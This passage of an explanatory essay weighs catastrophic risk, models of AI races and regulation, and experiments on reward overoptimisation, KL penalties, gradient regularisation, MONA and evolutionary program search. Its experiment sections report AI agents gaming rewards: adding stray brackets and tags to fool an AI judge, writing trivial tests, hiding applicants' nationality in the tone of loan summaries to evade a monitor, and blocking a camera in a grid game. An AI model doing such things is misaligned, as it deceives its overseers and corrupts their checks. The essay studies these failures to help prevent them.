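Nick Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot protect humanity from extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure. Small risks of such a failure add up over many trials, as they did over a quantilizer's repeated decisions. If each trial independently has probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)^n:

| Chance of ruin per trial | Survive 10 trials | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 trials |
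|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A run of safe trials is not very reassuring when the danger is rare. At a 1% risk per trial, ten trials will all end safely about 90% of the time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This record is good evidence about common harms but much weaker evidence about rare, permanent ones.

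The table assumes that people learn nothing between trials. If each safe trial instead taught them enough to cut the next trial's risk by a tenth, the risks would be 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These risks would add up to only 10%, and the chance of survival would never fall below about 90%, however many trials there were. Wildavsky's argument can therefore work even when some errors are final, provided that ordinary errors teach people how to prevent the final ones. If the two kinds of error have different causes, engineers could fix hundreds of small faults without making ruin any less likely.

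For a single decision about whether to wait, the comparison is simpler. Waiting is better when

reduction in the probability of ruin × value at stake > benefit forgone.

Suppose waiting a year forgoes 1 unit of benefit, while ruin would destroy 200 units. If a year of research lowers the risk of ruin from 3% to 2%, waiting saves 0.01 × 200 = 2 units on average, so it is worthwhile. If research lowers the risk only to 2.8%, waiting saves 0.4 units on average and is not worthwhile. Even a 50% risk is no reason to postpone a technology if research cannot reduce it, though it may be a very good reason never to build the technology.

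If someone treats ruin as infinitely bad, the formula implies that any reduction in risk, however small, justifies waiting. Wildavsky objected to this kind of argument because it could rule out nearly any trial. Such arguments also leave out the risk that waiting will itself be fatal.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who study AI regulation disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo class *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, as a model of learning by waiting, in which people find out about a technology's dangers as time passes. If harm may be irreversible, slower adoption lets them learn more before they commit.

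Koh and Sanguanmoo class a 2025 model by Joshua Gans as learning by doing. In the model, people discover a technology's harms by using it, so a regulator who delays its use also delays that discovery.

An invented example shows how much these assumptions matter. A new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being harmful, and people can use it for two years. A year of full use has a value of 10 if the technology is safe and -30 if it is harmful. People can wait for a year, release the technology fully, or try it at a tenth of full scale and then decide. If harm is permanent, it continues in the second year at the scale people chose in the first.

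| What reveals the danger | Harm | Wait | Small trial | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Permanent | **8** | 7.6 | 4 |
| Time | Reversible | 8 | 8.2 | **10** |
| Use | Permanent | 2 | **7.6** | 4 |
| Use | Reversible | 2 | 8.2 | **10** |

When time reveals a permanent danger, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because people release the technology in the second year only if it is safe. Full release is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. These conditions favour Acemoglu and Lensman's slower adoption. When only use reveals the danger, people learn nothing by waiting, and the value of waiting drops to 2. Gans's argument for early use is most convincing if people can also reverse the harm.

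The best choice also depends on the size of the harm. If a year of harmful use caused a loss of 50 instead of 30, waiting would be best whenever time revealed the danger, even if the harm were reversible.

When harm is permanent and only use can reveal it, the small trial is best. As with Goldilocks' Law, a moderate choice can beat both extremes. Wildavsky also favoured sampling the unknown in small doses. But the example assumes that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm. If even a small trial could cause the full permanent loss, its value would fall to −3.2, because people would take the whole risk for a fraction of the first year's benefit. Unlike a new crop tested in one field, an AI system able to copy itself onto other computers might not stay within its trial.

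Small trials can also miss dangers that appear only at large scale or after many years of use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this by including both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it ignores some of the harm to others or receives an unusually large share of the gains.

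They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The firm may go more slowly, and because it is keener to expand than society is, any decision to hold back also benefits society. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) similarly recommends a fixed tax on risky research with a strict quota on experiments, much like the "sandboxes" in which regulators let firms test products.

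These results support limits that leave room for learning, but they do not determine the right speed. To set the cap, the regulator must still estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly people will find out.

### Racing against other developers

Standard investment theory advises delay when an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. A company that waits may only let a rival go first. If the rival's catastrophe would hurt the company as much as its own, the risk of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait, and it decides based on its fear of coming second.

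*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. As more firms enter, each gives a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

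For example, suppose two firms could each build AGI. There is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 300, whichever firm builds it. Otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm that races alone can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning and can expect −55.

| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | −90 |
| Firm races | −20 | −55 |

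Racing is a mistake if the rival stays out, but if the rival races, racing too is better than staying out and losing 90 on average with no chance of the prize.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few developers. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving them enough support to work on both safety and new capabilities.

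The firms in this model get safety by spending resources on it. Wildavsky and Gans emphasise learning from using a technology, and a market where companies learned from one another's accidents might behave differently.

### What credible commitments change

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes make the race safer by convincingly committing to slower development. Its rivals then slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. In the two-firm example, if one firm could prove that it would stay out, the other would prefer to stay out too.

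*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) compares this situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, with a 50% chance of extinction if the first builds superintelligent AI, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the first country has good reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A country may therefore start a race because it assumes its rival will rush.

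A bigger prize can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the winner in the two-firm example gains 200 instead of 100. If the rival stays out, racing is now worth 50 and staying out is worth 0. If the rival races, racing is worth −20 and staying out is worth −90. Both firms therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. If only one firm promised to stay out, the other would get the prize, so a commitment has to bind both. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support regulation of their own industry for this reason.

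Neither game fits a leader who does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that such a leader might race regardless and refuse any agreement to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a rule binding every company could achieve. Gan models a "takeoff" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan initially assumes that three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

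| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves much less. Gan calculates that when one company among equals slows down a little, its rivals also slow down only if

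prize for winning ÷ value each company keeps anyway > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of companies. With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With five it is 15, and unless the prize is enormous, the others speed up. This makes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result about commitments less certain in a crowded market.

The large benefits from delay in Gan's model depend on safety knowledge growing steadily during the wait. Each extra month cuts the remaining danger at every later stage by about 8%. If knowledge did not grow, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development.

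Better safety research can also encourage companies to race faster. In Gan's model, making the research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

Companies might sometimes restrain themselves without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose.

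The firms in this model consider only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to restrain them could still be far too high for everyone else. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A promise to slow down is more credible if rivals can check what a firm has built as well as what it has released.

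### The costs of slowing down

Even a perfectly enforced slowdown would have drawbacks. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint and still takes these drawbacks seriously. If safe superintelligent AI could cure diseases, people would die waiting for it. Civilisation would also remain exposed for longer to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that such AI might reduce.

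Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom finds that they would usually benefit from no more than a few years' delay, even if the initial risk from AI were as high as 99%. As in the one-period formula, the result depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls.

Let m be the yearly risk from everything else, and suppose that another year of research would lower the risk from AI from p to p′. If survival is all that matters and safe AI would remove the other risks, waiting is better when

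(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20% and that research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year. The best delay then depends heavily on m:

| Yearly risk while waiting | Source of the figure | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Bostrom's estimate of a living person's risk of death | None |
| 0.75% | Carlsmith's estimate of the same risk | 10 years |
| 0.1% | Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from causes other than AI | 29 years |

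Bostrom's figure assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks the figure is too high and instead divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people. The lowest figure suits someone who cares mainly about future generations, and so puts the survival of civilisation above any one person's lifespan.

The longer delays assume that research progresses at the same rate throughout, which may be too optimistic. Carlsmith expects the easiest gains to come in the first years, and thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile in a well-coordinated world. But he rejects waiting for a formal proof of safety, because other risks accumulate in the meantime.

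Secret projects could also undermine a real slowdown. Carlsmith cites an estimate that improved algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but to be sure nobody was secretly improving them, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

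Restraint could also help authoritarian governments catch up, or it could concentrate control of AI in one international project. Carlsmith worries less about regulation within a country, because a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any. Between rival countries, inspectors might need to see secret designs, and each government fears the inspectors would pass its designs to the other.

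During a pause, Carlsmith would let researchers keep studying real systems, use AI to help with safety research, and move to the next stage once the evidence was good enough. This would preserve many of the small trials that Wildavsky valued and postpone trials that might end in ruin. But regulators would have to judge in advance which trials were that dangerous, and Wildavsky doubted that they could usually predict this.

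## Training experiments that vary the strength and limits of optimisation

Small training runs are among the least expensive trials in AI research, so researchers can repeat an experiment at many strengths of optimisation. If a limit is too loose, they can delete the spoiled model and train another under a tighter limit. They do need to be able to tell when true value starts to fall.

### Overoptimisation against a stand-in for people

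Overoptimisation is the stage at which a rising proxy score comes with falling true value. It would take a great many human judgements to trace this fall accurately, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

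1. A language model answered a wide range of written instructions.
2. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked the results against the gold model.

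They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the gold model's curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

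RL: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The values depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, two invented values, best-of-n gives these results:

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
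| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

In this example, a developer who stopped at 100 candidates would get 94% of the largest possible gain, while one who continued to a million would lose nearly a fifth of it. With best-of-n, the number of candidates can be far from the best one without losing much of the gain, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of that number. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

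RL moves a model much further from its base policy than best-of-n does, and it needs more divergence to produce the same improvement or damage. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Training can change much of a model's wording without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. Wahi points out a similar problem with limits on prompt editing, since one added line may matter more than a long passage.

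Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. That is mildly reassuring about larger models, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

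Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because they were in its training examples, and then reward answers that are far too long. Independent errors with light tails cannot explain the fall, because true value would then keep rising with the proxy score.

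Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty therefore had the same benefit as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their runs without a KL penalty were still limited, because PPO, the RL algorithm they used, restricts how much each update can change the model.

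Some later methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that the RL formula fits their curves well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation a proxy can support

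If more data makes a proxy more reliable, a limit on optimisation that suits a poor proxy may be too strict for a good one. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the limit should grow with the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to every test question.

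Their theory says that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is the smaller, the limit is holding back improvements that the proxy could support. When log M is the smaller, the data are the bottleneck, and loosening the limit adds nothing except a risk of overoptimisation. Each doubling of the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

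The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment supports diminishing returns from extra data more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the gold model's choices. They selected and reweighted existing answers without training the language model, so the results might differ with RL.

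Developers can also update the proxy during training. Using their RL formula, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model in each, would add βd log k to the final gain. They assumed that every round would behave like the first, and did not test the prediction.

With a fixed proxy, developers may be able to find the best amount of optimisation directly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under common conditions, true value has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

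They also tuned a gentler method called soft best-of-n, which chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). If two candidates score 1 and 0, the higher scorer has a 50% chance of being chosen at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1, and 99% at λ = 5.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single request for a summary, then made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. Ordinary best-of-n has a 40% chance of drawing at least one answer from that top 5% with 10 candidates, and a 92% chance with 50. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

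A more realistic test used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Tuning λ recovered the peak gold-model score where overoptimisation occurred. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no optimisation.

The tuning needs true scores at least once. A company could get them from experts or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If the company's only measure of quality has the same faults as the proxy, the procedure will find the wrong stopping point.

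### KL penalties in reasoning training

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers do not need a reward model to predict what people will like. This weakens the usual reason for a KL penalty, because a correct answer is still correct when the model reaches it in an unfamiliar way. The penalty may also discourage reasoning that the base policy rarely produces.

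*DAPO* (2025) describes a widely cited training method with no KL penalty. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares every answer with the group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so DAPO uses only questions with mixed results.

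DAPO still limits individual updates, but it doesn't limit the model's total change over training. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), DAPO's upper clipping value is 0.28, so raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than 28% in one update brings no further gain. But the increase is measured from a recent version of the model, and ten such increases in a row would make the token about twelve times as likely.

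*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason at great length, also drops the KL penalty. ProRL (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current model, so the penalty holds the model near its recent behaviour instead of its original one.

In theory, these resets are equivalent to gradually weakening the penalty. The ideal policy after one round multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), where U is the proxy score and β is the penalty strength. After a reset, another round multiplies by the same factor, for a total factor of e^(2U/β), which is what a single round with half the penalty would give.

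In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold model to compare the results with summaries written by people. A model with 1 billion parameters won 62.2% of comparisons when trained with a fixed penalty and 78.1% when trained with resets. No weaker fixed penalty matched the result with resets. For the best-performing of the four models, however, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

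Comparing DAPO's scores with ProRL's would not show what the penalty does, because DAPO trained a model of 32 billion parameters on mathematics, while ProRL trained one of 1.5 billion on a wider mix of tasks. Ackermann and colleagues isolated it by training the same models with and without a penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In half the runs, a fixed rule checked each answer and its format. In the other half, a small language model judged correctness instead, with the right answer available to it. The table gives accuracy on test questions:

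| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the larger model's by half a point, which supports DAPO's choice to drop the penalty. When an AI judge marked the answers, training without the penalty left the larger model performing far worse than before training, and adding the penalty prevented this collapse. The smaller model gained 3.5 points from the penalty, but this is too close to the variation between runs to be strong evidence that the penalty helped.

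Even with the penalty, the larger model did 17 points worse under the AI judge than under the rule. The penalty prevented much of the damage the faulty judge would have caused, but a better way of checking answers helped more.

### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation, the method in the table's last row, does not tie a model to its base policy. The gradient measures how steeply the average proxy score changes as training makes small changes to the model's parameters. Training then maximises

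average proxy score − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues reason that a reward hack often depends on fine details. If a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has a particular arrangement of brackets, a slight change loses the reward. A good answer can usually survive small changes in wording. A model that avoids steep slopes should therefore find fewer hacks, while remaining free to move a long way from where it started.

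They also tested the method on general instructions from a dataset called AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training and later compared each model's answers with reference answers:

| Training | Win rate, 0.5 billion parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 26.3% |
| RL with no penalty | 12.8% | 44.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 52.8% |
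| RL with gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 59.2% |

Here both limits improved the result, and gradient regularisation improved it more. Because the same AI model supplied the preferences and judged the final results, the test could not detect errors in its judgement.

Another test used MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, with a rule to check the answers. After 1,000 training steps, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with it. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest kept improving. Stopping at step 250 would have avoided the decline. With regularisation, training could continue, and accuracy on the hardest questions reached 16.2%.

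The extra calculation raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little because generating the answers takes over seven seconds. In the GSM8K runs, models trained with the regularisation followed the required answer format slightly less well. For general instructions, resetting the reference model worked slightly better when the reward model was very accurate.

The main risk is that some hacks may not depend on fine details. If a judge gives high scores to any confident answer, right or wrong, a model could raise its score in many ways, and avoiding steep slopes would not prevent this. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but they accept that their method could encourage reward hacking in such cases. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

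### Three remedies for one hack

In the GSM8K experiment, models trained without a penalty raised their marks from the AI judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. A developer who noticed this could respond in several ways:

- **Weaken the pressure.** Ending training sooner would leave less time for the trick to spread, but would also forgo any real progress still to come.
- **Improve the proxy.** A judge that ignored brackets and tags would allow more training, until the model came across another flaw.
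- **Restrict the action.** A program could strip out the tags before the judge reads the answer. This would stop that trick completely and leave every other trick available.

These remedies can produce the same improvement in a single test, so developers can easily credit the wrong one. In the MATH runs, for example, a developer who stopped at step 250 might conclude that the model had learned all it could, even though a different kind of limit allowed further progress.

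Limits and better judges can also partly replace each other. Ackermann and colleagues found that a model trained with gradient regularisation and a weak judge could match one trained without it under a stronger judge. A company that can't afford a better judge might therefore choose a limit instead. If it later buys the better judge but keeps the limit, it may lose improvements needlessly, as Aouad and colleagues' formula predicts.

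A restriction can fail even when a model obeys it. In an experiment with loan applications, a model was not allowed to mention an applicant's nationality, but it found another way to pass on the information. The experiment was one of three tests of MONA, a method that changes which behaviour training rewards.

### MONA and short horizons

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Ordinary RL gives an early action credit for everything that follows:

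reward now + all later rewards.

An agent may therefore learn to prepare a hack in one step and profit from it in the next. MONA trains each action on

reward now + overseer's approval.

The overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. A trick whose benefit comes later gets no extra reward unless the overseer happens to approve of the preparation.

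In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to write tests for a small program and then write the program. The agent earned reward for correct tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the agent earned less of the reward measured in training, but it wrote more varied tests and its programs did better on a hidden set of good tests.

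The loan experiment also had two steps. The agent summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

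With ordinary RL, the agent earned an average reward above 0.4 by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, then using the tone to make its decision. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. With MONA, the agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference. Its average reward was as much as 0.6 lower than with ordinary RL, but all of that difference depended on using information that the designers wanted the agent to ignore.

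The researchers used a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but they once accidentally made it reward such mentions instead. The agent trained with ordinary RL still hid the information in its tone. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

The remaining test, Camera Dropbox, used a simulated grid of 16 squares. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data. Ordinary RL hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. With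 MONA, the agent gave up only the second box's reward, which the designers had not wanted it to have.

Farquhar and colleagues also started training an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped doing this when trained with MONA, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep agents from discovering it. Less accurate approval made the intended behaviour harder to learn. Letting the agent optimise over a few more steps made it easier, but the hack returned when the horizon was too long.

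The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to sway that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Real overseers will be less reliable than a perfect one, so Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a program trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version produced no reward hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking means little. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might improve it or bring the hack back.

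MONA does not stop hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattery is similar, because a single pleasing reply can earn the reward immediately.

MONA's larger drawback is that it discourages good plans that the overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. They prove that, with ideal training and approval based on an expert's expected results, MONA does at least as well as that expert, so it is not limited to imitation. But they do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still notice and fix most reward hacking before it does serious harm.

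### Rare disasters and rare discoveries

Every failure in these experiments was reversible. A bad summary received a low score, a blocked camera affected one round of a game, and the researchers could reload an earlier model at any time. The results were mostly averages, which can hide a rare disaster.

Clean test results are also weak evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 failures in a million decisions.

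A gold model also has faults. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would score the trick highly, as would a proxy trained on the gold model's choices, so the experiment would count it as a success. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their models were too weak to do.

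According to Farquhar and colleagues, fixing reward hacks as they appear works only if someone notices the problem, finds a repair that does not break the system, can switch the system off and replace it, and does all this before serious damage occurs. A laboratory experiment on a small model meets these conditions almost automatically, so its success is little evidence that the approach would work for a capable system that many people already depend on.

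Small experiments can also understate the losses from limiting optimisation. School mathematics, short programs and a grid of 16 squares offer almost no chance of a discovery that would surprise an expert, so a limit can prevent few such discoveries. To measure this loss, researchers would need tasks where the best solution looks wrong at first but a reliable test eventually proves it right. Go is such a task, because its rules determine who won.

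## Experiments in which AI agents or programs compete and evolve

Answers to some mathematical problems can be checked as dependably as the result of a game of Go. The best way to pack circles into a square may be unknown, for example, but a computer can easily check whether the circles in a proposed packing overlap. Researchers have let large numbers of AI-written programs compete on such problems, and selection has produced solutions that people had missed.

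### Programs that compete for a score

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a simple program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs.
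3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The best of these join the pool that the language model draws on next, and the cycle repeats.

Most of the competing programs search for an answer rather than contain one. The evaluator gives each of these programs a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A single slow rewrite by the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of possibilities.

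Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, which beat a method from 1969. Its rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a related Google system, ERA, generated 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US government's official combination of expert forecasts.

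Critics of limits do not want to lose discoveries like these. Georgiev and colleagues also found some support for the claim that variation helps. Runs that used only a powerful language model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a much cheaper one. The cheaper model's suggestions were generally worse, but they may have helped because they were different.

Restricting the number of trials can also hide a good method. *EvoX* (2026) introduces a successor to AlphaEvolve that evolves its own search strategy along with the programs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran EvoX and two similar systems, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on several tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, EvoX had the worst average score per run but came first when the researchers compared only the best of each system's 40 runs. Extra runs barely helped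 on a different task, where the best of 40 EvoX runs scored almost exactly the same as an average one.

Much of the competition between programs is wasted effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems, with 100 rounds of search per run. On mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six rewrites away from the starting program, and most of the other rewrites were dead ends. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

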